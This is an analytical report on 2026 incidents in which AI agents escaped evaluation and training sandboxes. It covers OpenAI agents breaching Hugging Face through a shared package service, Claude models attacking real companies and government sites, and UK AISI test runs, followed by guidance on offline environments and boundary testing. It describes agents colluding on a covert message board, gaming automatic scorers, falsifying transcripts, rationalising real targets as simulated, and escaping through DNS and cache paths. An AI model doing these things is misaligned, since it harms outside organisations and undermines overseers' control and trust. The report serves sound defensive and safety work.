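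Isolation from the internet and isolation between sandboxes both failed at Artifactory. It could fetch files from outside, so it formed an indirect path to the internet, and it contained flaws nobody had yet discovered. It also didn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents in different sandboxes could exchange information through it without exploiting any flaw. On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, and the agent then got out through Artifactory.

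OpenAI has since reconstructed the sequence, which began two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet through Artifactory and fails |
| May 12–13 | Agents begin exchanging information through Artifactory |
| By May 26 | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the forbidden access |
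| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory unavailable, a second alert follows, and OpenAI takes the service offline |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw in Artifactory |
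| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link to Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, suffered the most serious outside damage. Agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets. They gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a storage account belonging to a customer of another company, and took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left accessible without a login. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the application belonged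 to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, which suggests the agents were still pursuing their assigned task after escaping. Modal reported no breach of its own platform.

On July 19, agents also compromised OpenAI's systems, using a publicly known kernel flaw to take control of a research machine and then spreading through the connected environment. They gained administrator control of a cluster and created connections that may have exposed part of it to traffic from the internet. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data in this incident.

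The alert on July 19 came eight days after the breach of Hugging Face began and concerned activity inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already detected the intruder on its own. OpenAI connected the alert to the breach only when the two companies compared notes and found they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

Detection was much slower if measured from the first warning. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around May 26, about 55 days before containment began on July 20. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July, even though staff had already linked the June 27 alert to it. The monitoring tools had worked at least twice by then, so the delay was mainly a failure to act on what they showed.

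On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new workloads and limited the requests that agents could make. These were sensible responses to the flaw it had found, but Artifactory could still reach outside sites, so the sandboxes were safe only if it had no other flaw. Agents found another one the day after testing resumed. Removing Artifactory's own route to the internet would have protected the sandboxes against both flaws.

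Training may have made the agents more likely to look for such routes. The research model had trained during the weeks when Artifactory offered unintended internet access. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI found agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe their environment when their intended tools failed, and that some earned rewards for it. A boundary fault in training can therefore affect how the model behaves in later tests, even after engineers fix the fault.

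### What METR found

At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company's premises studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers July 7 to 13. The researchers worked from a copy of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the models' written reasoning.

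They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents had found it within a few hours of its first message. About 700 of the 1,200 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. At the height of the attack, about 60 per cent of the messages and files related to it.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, at most about 6 per cent used the board. METR concluded that the agents who did use it reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Isolation between runs therefore protects more than the accuracy of scores, because it would also have kept each agent's discoveries in its own sandbox.

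The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, and only secondarily to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which contributed to their search for other routes. According to OpenAI's own analysis, summarised in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent.

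METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it saw were small. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary of the same title that agents altered some other logs, but that the team never saw them change the source of the transcripts. This is modest evidence for keeping the main record out of an agent's reach, though it covers only one week. Greenblatt also estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity.

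METR acknowledges several limits to these findings. The researchers had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR reports that this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The most important limit for the subject of isolation is that the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the breach. The explanation of why the barriers failed therefore still depends on OpenAI's account, though METR's work is strong evidence of what the agents did.

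*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to communicate, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents by late September. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. All the activity OpenAI had reported by then took place on or before July 20, so these cases became public at least weeks after they happened.

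### Anthropic's tests with an unintended connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases that occurred during capture-the-flag tests. In these tests, a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environments. The models ran without cyber safeguards.

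The environments were supposed to be offline, and the models were told so in their prompts. But the machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies that neither had noticed. The models could therefore get out without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every internet path before testing and monitoring the logs live.

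Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access. It found that models had broken into real systems in six of them, and four of those six involved the same company. That rate, about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often a connected agent attacks outsiders, because many of the runs may have had no working connection.

The first review was also incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found some it had missed from tests that also had internet access, including a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*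 (2026) reports that the search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but an AI model did most of the reading, so the search could still have missed something.

| Model | What the agent did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
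| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Argued that the environment was simulated and continued |
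| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The package stayed online for about an hour before the public registry's security systems removed it. Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 case the worst in its external effects, since the model reached several hundred rows of a company's production data. It considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying for what it revealed about a model.

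Detection took months. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It did not find the January incident until August, about seven months after it happened. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so anyone monitoring it would have had time to intervene.

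In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had wrongly been told that they were offline. By September, it thought it had put too much trust in what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued attacking in most reruns.

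In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always described the environment as simulated before acting, and in this case they were right, so the rates may not apply to real systems. Even so, 30 per cent is far too high for testers to rely on a model to stop when it finds an open connection.

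Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that the models should also have behaved better once the isolation failed. A wrong setting made the attacks possible, and they caused damage because the models were willing to continue.

The fault lay with environments that an outside partner had built. Anthropic separately reviewed recent tests of unreleased models in its own sandbox software and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Misconfigurations therefore seem fairly common even when a developer controls the whole environment, and most of them probably never become public.

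### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks, or cyber ranges, by having seven models look for protected data on them. It did 122 runs with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. The agents ran in sandboxed virtual machines meant to keep them away from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

No comparable barrier separated the agents from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI deliberately enabled internet access, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests. The agents needed it to download tools, and the institute also wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. The weakness was that the agents had much broader access than the task required. They also had no explicit instructions about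 how they could use it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

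The open connection also weakened the separation between runs. Later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left on a public site. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. The sandboxes were not directly linked, but all could reach the same websites, so the internet became an indirect path between them, much as Artifactory had inside OpenAI.

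The unsanctioned activity took place between July 25 and 28. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, but it still detected the activity within three days of the first action, far sooner than in Anthropic's cases.

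Some tasks had faulty prompts that led agents to conclude there was no solution within the rules. The faulty prompts were only part of the explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project. Anthropic published its own assessment of the case at the same time.

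Instructions alone would be a weak safeguard, because Anthropic's reruns of its own incident suggest that Mythos 5 may continue despite strong hints that its targets are real. The network itself therefore has to restrict what the model can reach. A clearer statement of scope might still have helped at the start, and UK AISI treats the lack of one as a contributing cause. UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding the finer controls already used in its other evaluations to its cyber ranges.

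### Claude's actions on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a milder group of cases, which came from various evaluations and staff's everyday use of Claude rather than from one hacking test. The models had some access to the live web, and the boundary consisted mostly of limits on what they should do there.

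Anthropic sorts the cases into four kinds, in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, bypassed restrictions on data access, or bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. In the last kind, the control applied to one tool and did not cover every way of getting the same result. In the other three, Claude could already reach the site, and no network rule distinguished between reading a page and acting on it.

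Some of the affected sites were run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the effects as minimal. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide to a local police department, leaving the name and contact fields blank. Nobody has published detection times for the whole group of incidents.

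A single false form is a small harm compared with the breach of Hugging Face, but it is harder to prevent with segmentation. A firewall can block or allow a website, but if a test needs the site, the firewall will usually let a harmful request through along with the harmless ones. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

### OpenAI's incident of September 20

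By September, OpenAI had announced improvements to its sandboxes and monitoring. On September 20, an internal research model working on an information-search task in a training run sent queries to a public chatbot, even though it was not supposed to have internet access.

Isolation failed this time because a DNS server was misconfigured. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the fault as a gap in DNS filtering. OpenAI had blocked ordinary web traffic, but the DNS server could still pass data to and from outside systems. Designers may overlook this connection because almost every program needs name lookups. Artifactory had also provided an indirect path in July, but in that case the agent needed a previously undiscovered software flaw.

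OpenAI detected this incident much faster. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The contact with the chatbot is the only outside effect OpenAI has described. Kahn also reports evidence from the research firm Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, but neither the attempt nor any link to the DNS fault has been confirmed.

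OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days while it closed the gap and tested the system further (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*).

### Whether better isolation would have prevented each case

This section compares three measures. Correct segmentation here means rules that block every direct or indirect path from the sandbox to the internet, except to destinations the task needs. A verified configuration means testers check before the run that the environment has exactly the connections its designers intended. A full air gap means the model, the testing program and the sandbox are all in one disconnected cluster.

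An air gap would, by definition, have kept every one of these agents off the internet. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from communicating through Artifactory or taking over machines inside the cluster. It would also have made some of the work impossible in its existing form, including UK AISI's test of models with live internet access and any everyday task that uses real websites.

Whether segmentation or verification would have helped is mostly a matter of judgement. In the Hugging Face incident, the evidence for segmentation is fairly good, because OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct attempt to get out on July 9 and the agent got out only through Artifactory. But agents later gained enough control of OpenAI's cloud systems to create new connections, so they might eventually have found another way out. Verification would have helped less, because Artifactory was connected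 by design and a check against that design would have passed. Only a check that also examined the design itself for indirect paths would have exposed the danger.

Anthropic's four cases show most clearly why isolation should be verified. Trying to reach an outside address from inside each environment would very probably have revealed the connection before any model used it. The same check would very probably have revealed OpenAI's DNS fault, if it had covered name lookups as well as web traffic. At UK AISI, internet access was intentional, so a check would only have confirmed that it was on.

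| Case | Correct segmentation | Verified configuration | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Probably, if Artifactory had no route to the internet (judgement) | Probably not, unless the check traced indirect paths (judgement) | Yes for the breach of Hugging Face; no for the message board or the damage inside OpenAI |
| Anthropic's four cases, January to July | Yes, if the rules had been in force; Anthropic shares this view | Very probably (judgement) | Yes, but the partner would have needed the weights |
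| UK AISI, July | Probably, if agents could only download approved tools (judgement) | No, because the connection was intentional | Yes, but the test would have measured something different |
| Claude on real websites, disclosed in October | Only in part, because some tasks needed the sites (judgement) | Probably not in most cases (judgement) | Yes, but tasks on the live web would have been impossible |
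| OpenAI, September 20 | Yes, if the DNS server had forwarded nothing outside | Probably, if the check covered name lookups (judgement) | Yes |

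## Replacing the live internet inside a closed environment

Developers want models that can search the web, operate websites and, in safety tests, attack computer networks. Models learn these skills through practice, and testers measure the skills by watching models use them. But an agent that practises on the real web can submit real forms, and one that practises hacking on real networks can damage them, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Engineers who cut the connection have to replace it, mostly with stored copies of the web, working websites on private servers and simulated company networks.

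### A stored copy of the web

To build a stored copy, engineers collect pages, either with a program that follows links or by recording what people and earlier agents requested. They save each page with its address and date, then build an index of which pages contain which words. A local search service uses the index to rank results, and a local server answers requests for the stored addresses. The environment's DNS server directs every website name to that local server, so the agent's browser works as usual. For encrypted sites, the local server can't prove that it is the real site, so engineers issue their own certificates for it and set the sandbox to accept them.

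An agent can search, read and follow links in such a copy without affecting anyone. Every run gets the same pages, so a change in the score is unlikely to come from a change on the web. The copy may still contain passwords and access keys that people have left on public pages. OpenAI's agents found and used such credentials in May and July. They don't work inside a closed environment because the agent can't reach the services that accept them.

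A stored copy works much less well for interaction. Many websites create a page only when a visitor types a query, logs in or places an order, and the copy has no response to a request that nobody recorded. OpenAI has its models practise searching, browsing and using web applications on stored content. Stored content can work for an application that runs entirely in the browser, but not for one that has to save a change on the original site's server.

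Missing pages are a problem even when an agent only needs to read. Suppose the copy holds 95 per cent of the pages that agents request, and a task needs ten pages. If each page is missing independently, the chance that all ten are present is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

| Share of requested pages in the copy | Tasks with every page present, 10 pages each | Tasks with every page present, 50 pages each |
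|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The real figures would probably be better, because missing pages often come from the same few sites and an agent can often find a fact elsewhere. Long research tasks still need a nearly complete copy, so it is safer to write tasks around the pages already in the copy than to use tasks written for the live web and hope the copy covers them.

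Some web caches fetch a page from the live web when they have no copy of it, which makes them an indirect path to the internet. OpenAI's older WebCache service gave some workloads controlled access to live content. On May 26, agents with that access created a repository on Hugging Face, so they could change an outside site as well as read it. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. In a closed environment, staff should fill the cache in advance, and the server should return an error for any page it lacks.

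### Working websites on private servers

For tasks that change something, such as placing an order, engineers can run whole websites inside the environment. WebArena, an early example released by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, includes an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software collaboration and a system for managing a shop's content. The researchers built the sites from open-source software, filled them with data from real websites and wrote 812 tasks for agents.

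Each site has a working database that records any order an agent places, so a scoring program can check the database instead of trusting the agent's report. Testers can restore the database before the next run. They can also let the agent make mistakes that would be harmful on a real site, such as deleting a customer's account.

These sites reproduce only the functions their designers included. Real online shops deal with payment companies, fraud checks and customer complaints, and their owners redesign them without warning. A private forum has no strangers to answer a post unless testers simulate them. An agent that performs well on four familiar sites may do badly on a fifth, so testers need many sites to measure general skill.

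A site that accepts posts can carry messages between runs, so each run needs its own copy. In the earlier training example with 16,000 sandboxes, separate copies of four sites would mean 64,000 running websites. Sharing a read-only copy of the web takes far fewer computing resources, which is one reason to use working sites only for tasks that need them.

### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network where people or agents can practise attacks. Engineers create virtual machines to act as office computers, servers and a staff directory, then install software with chosen flaws and add user accounts and files. They hide some target data and make sure at least one route leads to it from the agent's starting machine. They also save an image of the whole network so they can restore it for each run.

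SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* describes a commercial version. The company's specialists base scenarios on attacks they have carried out for clients, and each scenario has defined boundaries and a known way to complete it. UK AISI has thanked SpecterOps for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps is advertising a product, so its description is weak evidence of how realistic the ranges are. But having a known way to complete each scenario is useful because it helps testers tell whether the model failed or the network was broken.

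SpecterOps also offers to host the ranges, which saves work. But if the agent's sandbox stays with the tester, it needs a network connection to the hosted range, and the host's settings become part of the isolation boundary. The tester should check those settings as carefully as its own. In Anthropic's four incidents, the unintended connection was in an environment that a partner had supplied.

A range can reproduce lateral movement and long chains of attack steps, but it is worse at reproducing the people on a real network. Unless testers add defenders, nobody notices an alert, disconnects a machine or changes a stolen password, so a high score may overstate what a model could do against a well-defended company. A score may instead understate a model's ability if the range lacks the forgotten accounts and hasty exceptions to security rules that accumulate on real networks.

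Attackers also read documentation and download tools, which a range does not contain by itself. UK AISI's July test used ranges with live internet access partly for this reason. A package mirror and a stored copy of technical websites could supply most of this material without an internet connection.

The name of the simulated company affects safety. One of Anthropic's fictional targets shared its name with a real business, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that business when isolation failed. Engineers can use domain names ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register a public site under them, but these endings make it obvious that the exercise is a test. Testers who want an ordinary-looking domain name can register one and leave it unused, so that if isolation fails, requests for that name go to a domain they own.

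### The decisions of October 2026

On October 9, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, connects the decision to Claude submitting real forms and getting around site restrictions. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it now does all reinforcement-learning training of its frontier models on stored web content. It also blocks agents from the live internet in most of its evaluations.

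OpenAI calls the replacement an "offline world". It cited the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security as reasons for the change, and Constantin reports that the rule will stay until better safeguards are in place. The rule limits what agents may reach but doesn't apply to the outside connections that OpenAI's infrastructure still needs.

The two decisions differ in scope. Anthropic's suspension applies to its internal evaluations, while its August rules for outside testers still allow internet access in exceptional cases. OpenAI's decision covers training, which involves far more attempts, but only "most" evaluations, so some may still have live access.

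A general rule against using the live web in training runs makes faults in the boundary easier to recognise. Any contact between an agent and an outside site is then a fault, so a monitoring system can stop the run without distinguishing permitted requests from forbidden ones or judging what the agent was doing. The rule would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's September incident, since that model was already supposed to be offline.

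### Tasks that cannot be solved

Closing an environment breaks every task that depends on something outside it. On May 8, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and could not open the files. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the shared package service, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for it. Agents found more such notes the next day, and the notes grew into the message board that they used in the summer.

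Missing resources are therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance. The best evidence comes from ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in its internal evaluations. These tasks were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

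This comparison does not prove that impossible tasks cause escapes. Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable but very hard, and agents spend longer on hard tasks. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the board. Testers can act on both findings by removing broken tasks and limiting how long an agent may keep trying.

In training, the model can also earn rewards for getting around an obstacle. OpenAI asked one agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that the post showed a particular time. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward for completing the task.

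In a related experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulated hacking incidents afterwards, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The 80 environments allowed cheating, but their tasks were not necessarily impossible. The experiment therefore supports the broader claim that models learn bad habits from faulty environments, but it does not measure how much of the harm comes from missing pages or files.

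After its own incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm before a run that each task can be solved in principle. It warned in its guidance that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. The surest check is to run a known solution inside the closed environment, since a solution that worked on a connected computer may have used the internet unnoticed. Testers can repeat the check before each batch of runs, because a server may have failed since the last batch. They can also log every request for a missing page and add the pages that agents request most often.

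An agent should also have an acceptable way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Developers need to be careful about how they reward stopping in training. If a solution earns 1 point, a failure earns 0 and stopping always earns 0.1, a model gets a higher expected score by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 10 per cent. That may be reasonable for an impossible task, but it would also teach the model to give up on very hard ones. Developers could avoid this by including some tasks they know to be impossible and rewarding stopping only on those.

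If testers removed every unsolved task, they might miss a sudden gain in a model's ability, because the test would contain only tasks somebody has already solved. They could instead keep unsolved tasks in a separate group, with shorter time limits and closer supervision.

### How prompts describe the boundary

Anthropic advises phrasing network limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment, and this matters most when the boundary has failed. If an agent is told that there is no internet and then reaches an outside website, either the claim is false or the website is part of the simulation. The second explanation lets the agent continue. Anthropic thinks its models may have interpreted the evidence this way to preserve their original belief, which it calls motivated reasoning. An instruction applies whatever the network settings are, so an agent that reaches an outside site can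 stop without first deciding whether the site is real.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the simplest explanation for the incidents, that the models believed a false description they were given. Anthropic's reruns make this less convincing for Claude Mythos 5, which still attacked when there were clearer signs that it was not in a simulation. An accurate description removes one possible reason for attacking, but some models may attack anyway.

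OpenAI has more encouraging evidence about instructions. After the July incident, it built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, it found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the prompt and agent software from its released products instead of the short, general prompts it gives research models. The product prompt for Codex, its coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds. Because the prompt and software changed together, the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

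Training can involve so many attempts that a model would still leave its permitted scope many times after a hundredfold improvement. At a rate of once in 1,000 attempts, it would do so 16,000 times in 16 million attempts. The improvement would reduce that to 160 times.

Anthropic's advice on wording also applies to an offline environment. A tester might reassure the model that everything it can reach is a copy. If a fault later connects the environment to the internet, that statement becomes false, and the model will already have been told that its actions there are harmless.

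### What an offline test measures

An offline test is likely to understate what a model could do with the whole internet. The model may lack an obscure manual, details of a recently published flaw or a tool that nobody thought to include. Underestimating dangerous capabilities is a serious error, because the developer may choose weaker safeguards after a low score. Testers can reduce this error by giving the model more material than it is likely to need, including tools that a skilled human attacker would use.

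A stored copy also becomes outdated. A copy from six months ago may contain prices, laws and software versions that have since changed, and a test of whether an agent can find current news needs current pages. Newer models may have seen the stored pages during training, which would make a search task partly a memory test. Repeated training on one copy has a similar effect, because the model can learn which sites the copy contains and where the answers usually are. Developers can refresh the copy through controlled imports and reserve some pages only for testing, but if they replace all the pages at once, they can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

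Models may also recognise the environment as artificial from clues such as a site that accepts every login, a company with no old email or a certificate from an unknown issuer. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use, or more recklessly because it believes its actions have no consequences. Newer models may have done the latter in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

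Knowing that a network is artificial affects a model's behavior more in some tests than in others. When a tester asks a model to break into a range and it succeeds, that is evidence of ability even if the model knew. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model may not have tried its best. Tests of whether a model respects limits are the most vulnerable, because they depend on what the model thinks would happen if it broke those limits. Realistic names, files and histories are worth the extra work for these tests.

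### The case for some live tests

UK AISI allowed internet access in July partly because real attackers have it. Released agents also use websites that change daily and contain material nobody would think to put in a stored copy. A developer that tests only offline may therefore miss some failures until customers encounter them. Developers could also use live tests to measure how far offline scores are from real performance.

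That comparison would take many runs. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks offline and 50 of 100 live. The 95 per cent margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 14 points either way, so the two environments might be equally hard. With 1,000 runs in each, the margin falls to about 4 points. In UK AISI's July test, agents went outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). At that rate, 1,000 live runs would produce about 80 such cases. A test with narrower access and explicit limits should produce far fewer, but it would still use other people's systems to improve a measurement.

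For hacking tests without safeguards, there is a strong counterargument to the case for live access. Most of what an agent needs from the internet is information and software, and staff can bring in both. If a page is missing, the agent could request it, and a person could review it and add it for later runs. This is slow, and the first run may fail, but that failure only reduces the test's accuracy somewhat and doesn't harm outsiders.

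Tests on the live internet are easier to justify when the model is close to release and the tasks are ordinary web tasks. Testers can keep the model's production safeguards on, limit it to a few sites whose owners have agreed, and have a person approve any action that would change a site. Such a test measures the product customers will use, so its results should not be used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards.

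## Checking and monitoring the boundary

An isolation boundary can stop working as its configuration gradually changes, which engineers call drift. For example, an engineer might open a connection to fix an urgent problem and forget to close it, an update might reset an option, or a partner might rebuild a machine from an old template. Anthropic now uses software to review changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, which should catch some drift early. But that kind of review cannot detect changes someone makes directly on a machine.

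A short pilot will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, but a long programme of tests will probably encounter it. Testers therefore have to check the boundary before a test and monitor it during the test.

### Confirming the configuration

The easiest check is to compare the environment's settings with its design. Anthropic asks its outside testers to do this when they first build the environment and again before every evaluation.

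The team starts from a written list of permitted connections, like the one in the earlier example of a cyber-capability test. A program collects the actual rules from the firewalls, the hosts and the cloud provider, and blocks the test from starting if they differ from the list. It should also check settings that no firewall controls, such as whether the model provider's own web search is off, which version of the sandbox software is installed and which accounts can change the network rules. The program can save a hash of all these settings and recompute it during the test, so that any change triggers an alert.

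When two organisations share the work, both should approve the same list, which might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

This check finds departures from the design but not mistakes in it, so someone also has to trace the indirect paths.

### Attempting forbidden connections from inside

Correct settings may still not take effect, for example because a firewall failed to load its newest rules. The team can check for this by running a small, harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to make connections the rules forbid. No model is needed at this stage.

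The program tries to look up an outside name and to connect to an outside address, the tester's office network, the cloud provider's management interface and a neighbouring sandbox. The outside address should belong to a machine the tester owns and watches, because data can leave an environment even when no reply comes back. A program that only waits for replies might wrongly report that the connection failed.

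The program should also try one permitted connection. If that fails too, the program may be broken, and its failure to reach anything else doesn't show that the boundary works. Staff then look for the forbidden attempts in the firewall's log and confirm that each one raised an alert, which also tests the monitoring.

This check takes seconds, so testers can repeat it at the start of every run and at intervals during long ones. However, it is weak against unknown flaws because the program tries only what its author thought of.

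### Supervised attempts to escape

Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model under test look for unknown flaws in its own sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration without running anything. The testers then ask it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and there is no internet access. Ideally, the test takes place inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape leads only into another closed environment.

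Using the model under test to check the boundary makes sense because the boundary has to contain that model, which may be able to escape a sandbox that held last year's model. But the model could fail to report an escape, so the outer sandbox needs its own log, and staff should check that log instead of relying on the model's report.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists other ways to test safeguards, including using internal safety teams, hiring outside attackers, giving independent researchers access and rewarding people who report flaws. Outsiders are particularly useful because they don't share the designers' assumptions.

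A test without escapes is only limited evidence that the boundary is secure. If 300 independent attempts produce no escape, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 1 per cent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 attempts without an escape. Anthropic recommends testing at length before any evaluation because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs. Supervised attempts are more informative than ordinary runs because the model is looking for a way out, but they can't prove that there is none. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July.

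### OpenAI's boundary testing in October 2026

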